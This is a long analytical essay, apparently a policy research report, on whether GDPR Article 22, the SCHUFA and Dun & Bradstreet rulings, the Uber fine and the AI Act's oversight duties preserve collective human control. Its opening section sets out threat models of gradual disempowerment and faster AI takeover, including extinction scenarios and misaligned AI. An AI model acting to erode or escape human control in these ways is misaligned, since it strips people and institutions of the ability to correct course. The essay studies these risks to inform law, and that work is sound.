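# Whether human oversight and explanation rules in AI law protect collective human control

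## What structural disempowerment means and how to test a law against it

Laws on artificial intelligence often rely on two safeguards. Human oversight means that a named person can understand what an AI system is doing, overrule it and switch it off. A right to an explanation means that a person affected by a decision can ask why it was made. Both appear in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 and AI Act of 2024, and several other countries have adopted versions of them. Legislators wrote these rules mainly with individuals in mind, such as a job applicant rejected by a screening program or a family whose benefits stop without a stated reason.

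Some researchers worry about structural disempowerment, a loss of human influence over the economy, culture or the state that results from many separate acts of delegation to AI, even if no single decision is wrongful. It threatens collective human control, which is people's ability to decide together, through institutions, markets and politics, what large systems do and to change course.

A country could have both safeguards and still lose collective human control. Suppose a trained official oversees every automated decision there, and everyone who is refused a loan or a permit gets an accurate explanation. Over twenty years, the benefits office stops hiring caseworkers, until nobody there could run the service without the software. Ministers draft bills with AI advisers whose reasoning they cannot assess. A strike by bank staff no longer delays payments. Nobody has broken the law, and no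 individual has a complaint that a court would recognise. But when voters elect a government that wants to run the benefits system on other principles, it doesn't know how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses how AI could destroy humanity or end its influence, describes the extreme form of this process, in which people have also lost any realistic means of regaining their influence. At that point, "formal authority could persist while effective influence disappeared", though people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout.

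### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The best-known case that this could happen comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Position*, a paper for a leading machine learning conference. They first circulated the argument in January 2025, and they call the process gradual disempowerment to distinguish it from an AI system abruptly seizing power. They begin by asking why economies, cultures and states now serve humans tolerably well, which people tend to take for granted. Despite wars and pollution, populations have grown, become richer and lived longer over the long run.

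People exercise explicit influence over institutions when they deliberately vote, strike or boycott. They also have implicit influence, because institutions need human labour, thought and consent to function. A state that depends on soldiers, taxpayers and clerks has to keep them alive, reasonably well educated and willing to turn up, whatever its rulers think of them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argues that liberal democracy spread largely because countries with educated and free citizens built better armies and more productive economies. Dependence on people has constrained culture too, because ideas that left their followers unable to work or stay alive tended to disappear with them.

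AI that can do people's work removes institutions' need for them. This can happen even if no system malfunctions or turns hostile, as long as AI systems do what their operators ask and become cheaper and better than people at most of the jobs institutions depend on. People's explicit influence then weakens too, because much of its force came from that need. A strike works when the employer needs the strikers' labor. A government that relies on machines for its revenue and its army loses one of its reasons to care what voters will accept.

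The argument is that competition makes it hard for people to decline to delegate to AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how the early stages might look. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems and beats its rivals, and politicians with AI advisers win elections, so others copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's strategy, and the share price collapses because the AI's strategy was better. By that point, whoever holds back loses ground to competitors who don't.

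A person may be present at every step of this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that human workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants well before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If those teams win on efficiency while their output drifts from what people working without AI would have valued, economically and culturally important work will drift too. The study treats this as a possible route from "situational" disempowerment, which arises in one person's dealings with an assistant, to the more permanent and pervasive structural kind. This poses a difficulty for a law that relies on a person in the loop, since every such team includes a person.

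The last step connects the three domains. Powerful economic actors have always influenced governments, so an economy that no longer serves people will tend to push the state in the same direction. A state that needs its citizens less has less reason to protect their income or their vote. If it can also use AI to shape what they read and believe, they will find it harder to organise against these changes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of control could become permanent and, in the extreme case, might end in extinction. They also conclude that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

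This argument rests on incentives and history, with little measurement so far, and people who take it seriously differ widely about the odds. Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That estimate also covers faster AI takeovers, which Duvenaud thinks are likely to interrupt the gradual process partway. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

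Kulveit and colleagues discuss mandatory human oversight as one of several remedies, alongside taxes on AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI influence to be mostly "stopgaps". A human check gives up some of the speed or savings that made the AI attractive, and the more it gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it. Suppose a bank's credit model takes a second per application and its human reviewer takes ten minutes. If the model is usually right, the bank gains little from those ten minutes. As models improve, the same rule brings less benefit and a relatively greater burden. In politics, Duvenaud similarly predicts that candidates will promise humans in the loop, competitive pressure will prevent them from keeping the promise, and voters will go on electing people who make it.

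The prediction is weaker for a rule that binds everyone. If every bank in a market must keep its reviewers, no bank wins customers by dismissing them. The pressure then comes from countries outside the market that lack the rule, and from the temptation to keep reviewers on staff without having them review decisions.

### Who would be disempowered?

Critics have most strongly disputed the claim that all humans would be disempowered. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, accepts that wages may vanish but argues that money would still reach humans. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. People with money will still decide which films, news and companions sell. A few dozen people lead the main powers and the top AI companies.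 If their AI is aligned, meaning that it faithfully pursues what they want and tells them the truth, they would see their own disempowerment coming, and it is hard to see why they would allow it. The notes conclude that the convincing versions of the thesis either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated in a small group of humans. The author calls the notes very rough, based on a couple of days' reading, and guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

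The first question in reply is whom the AI is aligned *to*. A tax authority's AI would presumably serve the tax authority. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has next to no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. AI systems loyal to a ministry or a corporation could leave the minister or the chief executive in much the same position, signing whatever the systems send them. Ownership is also less secure than it looks, because it lasts only as long as a state enforces it. Without a job to fall back on, someone who loses their savings may not survive. And consumers get their tastes from the culture around them, so producers who supply nearly all of that culture will strongly influence what consumers want.

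Duvenaud also uses the royal comparison, along with the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still missed most of the new wealth. The royal comparison is flawed because the English kings' opponents beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, which looks more like a seizure of power than a gradual drift into a ceremonial role. Duvenaud also admits to having no "slam-dunk story" in which humans fail to keep even a small share of the proceeds.

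For testing a law, however, the two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that the mechanism is much more convincing as an account of how *most* people lose influence while those who own capital and control AI keep theirs. These elites would not need to plot a coup, only to let markets and competition run. Collective human control would be lost in that case too. Whether the elites eventually lose their influence as well matters a great deal for the future of the species, but hardly at all for whether an oversight rule protects everyone else.

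The notes also dispute that handing decisions to AI is bad, on the grounds that humans are often selfish and incompetent and well-aligned AI might govern better. That may be right, but it only concerns how well people would live. A society could live well and still have lost the ability to change course if the arrangement went wrong.

Jedlička (2026) makes a more sociological criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. The societies in them slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, mobilise and fight over new technology, and sometimes reverse a trend. Jedlička doesn't conclude that all will be well, and expects serious social conflict, perhaps even before the most advanced systems arrive. The criticism applies directly to AI law because oversight and explanation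 rules are one way a society pushes back. Each provision can be examined for whether it is strong enough and aimed at the right thing.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

Lawyers had noticed a related gap some years earlier. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguished three kinds of harm that AI can cause. A biased facial recognition system can cause all three. Individual harm occurs when the system leads to discrimination against one person of colour. Collective harm is the sum of such injuries across all the people of colour the system scans. Societal harm is a setback to an interest shared by everyone, including people the system never scans. In this example, that is the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

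Another of Smuha's examples is closer to the benefits office. Public officials increasingly use AI systems to help make decisions, and those responsible for the legality of the decisions may lack the knowledge to judge the system's recommendations. Smuha calls it "cold comfort" that the system only advises, because in an office with a backlog a thorough human review is just a source of delay. A claimant may be able to challenge a wrong decision, but the weakening of the rule of law also affects people who never make a claim and so have no decision to challenge.

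European law mostly relies on injured individuals to act, and Smuha gives three reasons why they often don't. People frequently don't know that an opaque system has harmed them, or cannot prove it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a case. People also consent to practices that benefit them personally, which can waive their own protection and make it harder for anyone else to act on their behalf. Societal harm is even harder to establish, because it tends to appear late and usually results from many organisations following the same practice, none of which caused the harm alone.

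Structural disempowerment fits that description closely, but it may not meet Smuha's definition of harm as a *wrongful* setback to an interest. The delegations in the gradual disempowerment argument need not be wrongful, and each may be lawful, sensible and welcome to the people it serves. So even if a legal system addressed societal harm, for example by letting citizens sue on behalf of the public, they might have no grounds to sue over these delegations.

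### The GDPR and the AI Act

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and covers AI only where it processes personal data. It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to process information about people, and the "processors" that handle the data for them. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Individuals have the right to see, correct or erase the data a controller holds about them, and to object to some uses of it. Article 22 concerns solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person made without meaningful human involvement. National data protection authorities enforce the regulation and can impose heavy fines, and individuals can also go to court. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "data omnibus", a set of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws that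 is still under negotiation.

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, works more like product safety law. It bans a few practices outright and sorts most other uses by risk. Its main duties fall on two kinds of organisation. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a credit-scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer (and, under the GDPR, the bank is normally the controller of its applicants' data as well). The strictest duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or because its purpose appears in a list called Annex III. The list covers eight areas:

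- biometrics, such as facial recognition
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment and the management of workers
- essential services, including credit, some insurance and public benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- the administration of justice and democratic processes

Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign people to do so. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, has postponed the high-risk rules.

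A GDPR right belongs to a person, who has to use it. Most of the AI Act's duties fall on companies and public bodies whether or not anyone complains, which partly addresses Smuha's worry about victims who don't know they've been harmed or don't sue. But these duties apply to each AI system separately.

### Four questions for any law

The argument for gradual disempowerment names particular mechanisms, and each of them suggests something to check in a legal text.

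1. *Which uses of AI does the law reach?* Implicit influence exists wherever an institution needs people. That includes warehouses, newsrooms, software teams and the offices where civil servants draft policy, and much of the work there never results in a formal decision about an individual. A law that applies only to such decisions, or only to listed purposes, could work perfectly inside its boundary while most delegation goes on outside it.

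2. *What does the law let people change?* Formal authority can outlast real influence, so it isn't enough that somebody has a right or a button. A claimant who gets one refusal overturned has changed one outcome, and the system will treat the next claimant as before. The power to alter the rule behind the refusals, or to withdraw the system, is much closer to collective control. It also matters whether anyone could use that power at a bearable cost, given the board whose share price collapses when it overrules its AI.

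3. *Does the law limit total delegation?* The loss comes from the sum of many acts, each acceptable when taken alone. An inspector who checks a thousand systems one by one, and finds a competent overseer beside each, has learned nothing about whether the institution could still manage without them. A limit on the total might take the form of work reserved for people, a duty to keep staff who can run the service by hand, or a body that tracks dependence across a whole sector.

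4. *Does the law survive pressure to weaken it?* If competition rewards whoever delegates most, the pressure on a costly safeguard grows as AI improves. A legislature may repeal the safeguard, narrow it or keep postponing it. Organisations may also leave it formally intact while the reviewer approves everything on the screen. The prediction that oversight rules are stopgaps stands or falls here, and so does Jedlička's expectation that societies push back.

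The drafters of most of these laws never promised what these four questions test for. A rule that gets a wrongly refused applicant a proper second look has helped that applicant, and failing all four tests is not a reason to repeal it. An individual right can also benefit people other than its holder. Smuha cites the Urgenda case of 2019, in which Dutch claimants successfully invoked human rights against their government over climate change, although she warns that such cases usually still depend on proof of harm to individuals. But it is a mistake to treat a country's full set of oversight and explanation rules as evidence that its people remain in charge.

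## GDPR Article 22 and the limit on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts the decisions that software may make about people on its own. Of the oversight and explanation rules in EU law, it comes closest to making human decision the default. As Rijo recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), a French law of January 1978 had already barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for rulings that assessed someone's behaviour. An EU directive of 1995 extended the principle to automated decisions in general. The GDPR kept this principle and added explicit references to profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan.

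A rule like this could reduce structural disempowerment, because an organisation that cannot legally let software decide alone has to keep people who can decide, and keep depending on them. Whether Article 22 has that effect depends on the word "solely" and on three exceptions.

### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 applies only under three conditions. An organisation has made a decision about someone, automated processing alone produced it, and the result has a legal or "similarly significant" effect on that person.

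A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an agency refuses a benefit or a company cancels a contract. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. Recital 71, one of the explanatory passages that precede the GDPR's articles, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Many everyday automated decisions fall below that threshold. In 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), said that targeted advertising usually doesn't affect people significantly enough to qualify, though it might if a lender repeatedly advertised expensive loans to people already in financial trouble.

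The Working Party required human involvement to be meaningful before a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated. Otherwise, a bank could avoid Article 22 by having a clerk confirm every decision without reviewing it. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result, the decision remains solely automated. The Working Party also asked organisations to record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky processing.

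An inspector can fairly easily check the criteria of authority, competence and access to the file. It is much harder to tell whether a reviewer who agrees with the system in 99 cases out of 100 has judged each case or just clicked through them, because if the system is accurate, the record would look the same either way. Useful evidence would include the time spent per case, the number of decisions reviewers overturn, and what happens to the reviewers who overturn them. The guidelines set no minimum for any of these.

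### The exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22 permits solely automated decisions in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has given explicit consent

A stricter rule applies to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which these decisions may use only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

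An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards apply after the automated decision, when a human looks at the case if the person asks. A law that authorises the automation must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but Article 22 doesn't list any minimum. A parliament can therefore choose the safeguards itself when it authorises its own tax office to automate decisions. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a suitable field for such laws.

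Together, the exceptions are relevant to most relationships in which people face significant decisions. Credit, insurance, employment and platform work are based on contracts, and public administration is based on statutes. Consent can cover much of the rest, though someone who needs a flat or a loan is in a weak position to refuse.

The word "necessary" limits the contract exception. The Working Party read it narrowly and held that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. But it accepted that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. Its example was a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and can't find suitable candidates without first sifting the applications automatically.

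Applicants who write with AI can send far more applications than they could in 2017, when that example was written. This makes it harder for an employer to read them all, which strengthens the employer's case that it needs an automated sift. The same could happen with insurance claims, complaints or appeals. The exception can therefore cover more decisions as automation spreads, even if the text of the GDPR stays the same.

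### A prohibition or a right to object?

Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision, and it appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object. This wording and placement support one reading, that an organisation may automate decisions freely until someone invokes the right. Article 22 can also be read as a prohibition, so that a solely automated decision is unlawful from the start unless an exception covers it. A regulator could then act even if nobody had complained.

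Suppose a lender uses a fully automated system to refuse 50,000 applicants, no exception to Article 22 applies, and 200 of the applicants know enough to object. If Article 22 is a right that applicants must invoke, the lender must give those 200 a human decision, but if it is a prohibition, all 50,000 refusals broke the law. Reading it as a prohibition partly addresses Smuha's worry about people who never find out that an opaque system has harmed them.

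The Working Party read Article 22 as a prohibition, and the article's structure supports this reading. People under the contract and consent exceptions can already demand human intervention. If the general rule only gave people that same right, the exceptions would leave them in roughly the same position as the rule. Recital 71 also lists the cases in which solely automated decisions "should be allowed", which would make little sense if they were already allowed until someone objected. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final word on interpreting EU law, agreed in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It called Article 22 a prohibition in principle and held that people need not invoke it individually for a breach to exist.

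Regulators have since used it that way. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaching what the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* calls the prohibition of fully automated decision-making, and for telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

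The case began with complaints from 171 individual drivers, which a French human rights league passed on, but the fine was for the practice as a whole. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable credit score from SCHUFA. The score was a probability, calculated from data about the person, that they would meet future payments. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The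 applicant complained to Hesse's data protection authority. When the authority declined to act, the applicant sued in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22.

SCHUFA's argument shows a gap in any rule about "the decision" when several companies contribute to it. One company may collect the data, another build the model and produce a score, and a third apply a threshold to it. If only the last step counts as the decision, the agency owes the applicant no explanation, and the bank can't give one because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. If a bank employee reads the score and types "refused", the whole process might fall outside Article 22 because the last step is no longer fully automated.

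The Court closed the gap on 7 December 2023 by holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The ruling brought credit agencies within Article 22 along with the lenders they supply, so an agency now needs its own exception. An agency usually has no contract with the people it scores, so the contract exception is hard to apply. The Wiesbaden court also doubted that the German provision on scoring could serve as an authorising law, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

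The most useful part of *SCHUFA* for collective control is its test, which depends less on whether a human took part than on whether the human's judgement made a difference. The gradual disempowerment argument rests on a similar distinction between formal authority and real influence. The court's reasoning would extend to a firm that scores job candidates or tenants, if employers and landlords nearly always follow its scores. The ruling also places the obligation on the scoring agency, which supplies scores to many lenders, so a correction to its model reaches everyone it scores.

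The word "strongly" weakens the ruling, because a lender that treats the score as one input among several may fall outside it, and the Court named no percentage or other threshold. The agency's legal position therefore depends on how its customers use the score, which the agency may not know. The ruling also does not stop anyone from using scores. A lender can comply by having its staff weigh the score against other factors, but if those factors are also model outputs, the staff may still contribute little to the decision.

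### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: the right to an explanation

An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know how the organisation reached it. The GDPR covers this in Article 15(1)(h), not Article 22. People can ask an organisation whether it has made an automated decision about them, and are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. For years lawyers disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71 mentions an explanation, but recitals are not binding, and the articles never use the word in this context.

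Case C-203/22, which settled much of the dispute, began with a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator refused a customer the contract because an automated credit assessment had found that she might not be able to pay. The company that produced the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, refused to explain it properly, citing trade secrecy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered it to disclose meaningful information, and an Austrian court later confirmed that the company had broken the GDPR. When the customer tried to have that ruling enforced, the Vienna city authorities decided that she had already received enough information. She appealed, and the administrative court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what an adequate explanation must contain and how to handle trade secrets.

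The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation. The organisation must explain, concisely and in terms the person can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. An algorithm or other complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither would be intelligible. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

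An organisation that claims a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the organisation's interests against the person's and decides what to release. An Austrian law normally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a compliant explanation.

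This helps the person concerned. For example, an agency might have to tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her current address for three years instead of one. She can then check the fact, correct it if it is wrong, and argue that it shouldn't have counted so heavily in her case.

Such explanations take the scoring rule as given, however. The applicant learns what would have to be different about her, but not how many people the address rule excludes, whether it predicts anything, or who chose it. The public would need to know these things to argue about the rule. The trade secret procedure has a similar limit, because the full information goes to an authority or a judge, with no provision for researchers, journalists or the applicant's neighbours to see it. People could pool the explanations they receive, but each would first have to request one.

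The explanation right is also tied to Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) requires an organisation to give meaningful information about the logic of its decisions, at least where they are solely automated. It generally doesn't require this if a human reviewer takes a meaningful part. A bank that hires reviewers to comply with Article 22 may therefore no longer owe applicants an explanation under Article 15(1)(h), even if its model still does most of the assessment.

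### The data omnibus

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The Commission's data omnibus of November 2025 proposed to say instead that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only under one of the three exceptions. The contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", for instance by a human.

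AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon what is now a "general ban". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, similarly described a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. These descriptions overstate the change a little, because the proposed words "only where" still forbid everything outside the three exceptions. The change of form would still matter in borderline cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly and would have less reason to read a list of permissions that way.

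The addition to the contract exception is much more serious. At present, a bank that relies on this exception has to show that automation is necessary, and it counts against the bank if a loan officer could have decided just as well. The Commission's wording would make it irrelevant whether a person could do the job, which is the question that bears on structural disempowerment. Every loan requires a decision, so a bank could argue that the decision is necessary for the contract and then automate it.

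The proposal then went to the Council of the EU, where member state governments negotiate on drafts prepared by the country holding the rotating presidency. The first draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*, the draft deleted the Commission's amendment and its accompanying recital, and so would have left Article 22 unchanged. EDRi welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the matter.

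They reopened it within two months. In an explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the presidency presented a compromise that several governments had asked for. The presidency said the new text preserved both "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions" and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22, combining the two earlier readings of the article as a prohibition and as a right. But recital 38 restored the Commission's idea that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation isn't the only way to make it.

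The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a further draft dated 21 May, restored the phrase "right not to be subject" in the article. Under its recital, an organisation may automate a decision even though a human could also make it. Where several automated solutions would be equally effective, the organisation should choose the less intrusive one. The comparison no longer includes a decision made by a human.

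Putting this in a recital weakens it, because recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a pro-reform commentary, complains that much of what remained of the Commission's data protection reforms had ended up in recitals and guidance. But courts turn to recitals to interpret open words like "necessary", so this one could still have considerable influence on how they read it.

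The Council expected to settle its position at the end of June but took the item off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Czech industry association AAVIT. On 21 October the member states agreed a negotiating mandate, document ST 14756/26, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Its treatment of AI training and cookie banners drew the most attention. The Council had already changed course on Article 22 between February and April, so the mandate may not repeat the May wording.

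Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate. Germany's reported objections had little to do with automated decisions. *Daten-Omnibus* (KIberblick, 2026) mentions weak protection for trade secrets, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) describes German complaints about the cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment.

The mandate is not law, and Parliament must adopt its own position before the two institutions can negotiate. Stroebele Romero reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) that Parliament's political camps still disagreed widely in early October. Rudl and KIberblick expect Parliament to adopt a position in February 2027. Until the amendment takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, together with the Court's reading of it as a prohibition.

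### Does Article 22 make human decision the default?

There is a reasonable case that Article 22 helps protect collective human control. Outside the exceptions, an organisation needs reviewers with authority and competence for every significant decision about a person. The Uber fine suggests that a contract with the people affected isn't enough to exempt an organisation, since Uber had one with its drivers. Needing these reviewers keeps the organisation dependent on people, which preserves a little of the implicit influence that full automation would remove.

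The number of people an organisation needs to comply with Article 22 depends on how much work it leaves to human reviewers. A hypothetical benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year, and each takes a caseworker three hours. If each caseworker works 1,600 hours a year, the office needs about 188 of them. If software prepares every decision and a person spends ten minutes checking each one, the office needs about ten people, and no decision is solely automated as long as the check is a meaningful review. If parliament authorises full automation with human review on request, and 2 per cent of claimants ask for a review that takes an hour, the office needs one or two reviewers. All three arrangements can comply with Article 22, which does not limit how many decisions an organisation may automate under an exception or require it to keep staff who could run the service by hand.

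Staff may become less competent as well as fewer. The first ten reviewers will probably be former caseworkers who know how to assess a claim from scratch, but their successors may only have checked the software's work. Those successors could still count as competent if competence means being able to operate the review process, and the guidelines don't require anyone to compare their knowledge with that of the earlier caseworkers.

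Article 22 covers only decisions about particular people made with their personal data, so much of what is delegated to AI falls outside it. If a ministry's AI advisers write the rules for housing benefit, the article does not apply, because the rules are not a decision about any one tenant. Yet those rules will affect more tenants than any single refusal. Most systems that choose what people see also fall outside the article, on the Working Party's view that advertising usually lacks a significant effect, so Article 22 does little to limit AI's influence on culture.

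Where Article 22 does apply, it mostly lets people change individual outcomes. The human who intervenes works for the organisation that made the decision, and may apply the same criteria as the machine. Regulators can do more, as the Uber case shows, because they can stop a practice for everyone. Even then, a company can usually comply by having somebody look at each case before the system acts. Article 22 does not address whether drivers should lose their income because of low customer ratings.

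Article 22 has a mixed record so far under political pressure. The Commission tried to loosen the contract exception seven years after the GDPR took effect, and the United Kingdom has already replaced its version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule. The Council deleted the Commission's change in February, which shows that resistance can work, at least for a while, and fits Jedlička's expectation that societies push back. The contract clause then came back in softer form, and Parliament has yet to take a position.

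Organisations don't have to wait for the outcome, because they can keep their reviewers but give them less and less time. To detect this, a regulator has to find out how reviewers work in practice at each organisation. The Uber case was simpler because it concerned fully automated decisions, yet the fine for conduct that began in 2018 did not come until August 2026.

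## The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying once a person takes a meaningful part in a decision, but the AI Act's duty of human oversight covers high-risk AI systems whether they decide alone or only advise. A bank or benefits agency therefore can't avoid the duty by involving an employee in the decision. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duty until December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

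### From the provider to the overseer

For example, a benefits agency might buy a system that scores each claim by how likely it is to be invalid and ranks the claims by score. Staff pay low-scoring claims quickly and investigate high-scoring ones before deciding. The system is high-risk because Annex III includes public benefits. The software company that sold the system is its provider, and the agency is its deployer.

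Article 14 of the Act mainly concerns the company. Its current wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. For instance, the agency's system might flag disabled claimants too often or delay payments to people with no savings.

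The agency might also gradually lose the ability to assess claims without the software. The purpose clause doesn't cover that loss unless someone can connect it to health, safety or fundamental rights. A lawyer could argue that the agency's dependence threatens the entitlement to social security recognised in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but would have to show how.

The company can build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, such as a screen showing which facts raised a claim's score. It can also specify measures for the agency to carry out, such as having a caseworker read the whole file before refusing a claim. Article 14 allows either approach or both, as long as the measures suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The company, which never meets the claimants, therefore makes the first decisions about how the agency's staff will supervise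 its product.

The company must also supply the system in a way that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
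- intervene in its operation or halt it safely, with a stop button or something similar

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's duties. Under paragraph 2, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in the work. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

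The caseworker who receives this assignment opens the claim at the top of the list. A recent change of address and a gap in employment have raised its score. She reads the file, finds that the claimant moved to care for a parent, and pays the claim. If she sees thirty such cases in a week, she can report a pattern, and if the scores stop making sense, she can halt the system. But she can't change how much weight the system gives to a change of address. She also rarely sees the claims at the bottom of the list, so she can't easily tell whether the system treats similar people differently.

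Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising people by their faces in a crowd. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. No other requirement in Article 14 specifies a number of people. In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, a false match can lead to arrest or deportation, but the requirement doesn't apply in these fields where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

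### What the duty leaves open

Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. A caseworker with four minutes per file could have the required competence and authority, although a regulator could argue that four minutes is too short to oversee the system "effectively".

The Act also sets no required override rate, which is probably sensible. If reviewers had to reject a tenth of the system's recommendations, they would reject some good ones to reach the target. A more useful rule, which the Act also lacks, would require the agency to add claims with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

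Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures. The agency needs enough staff to supervise the system, but it has no duty to keep enough to assess claims without it. This can make the stop button harder to use. If the agency receives 2,000 claims a week and has staff to assess 200 by hand, halting the system leaves most claimants waiting for their money. The caseworker has the legal power to halt it, but she would have to be very sure of her decision to do so.

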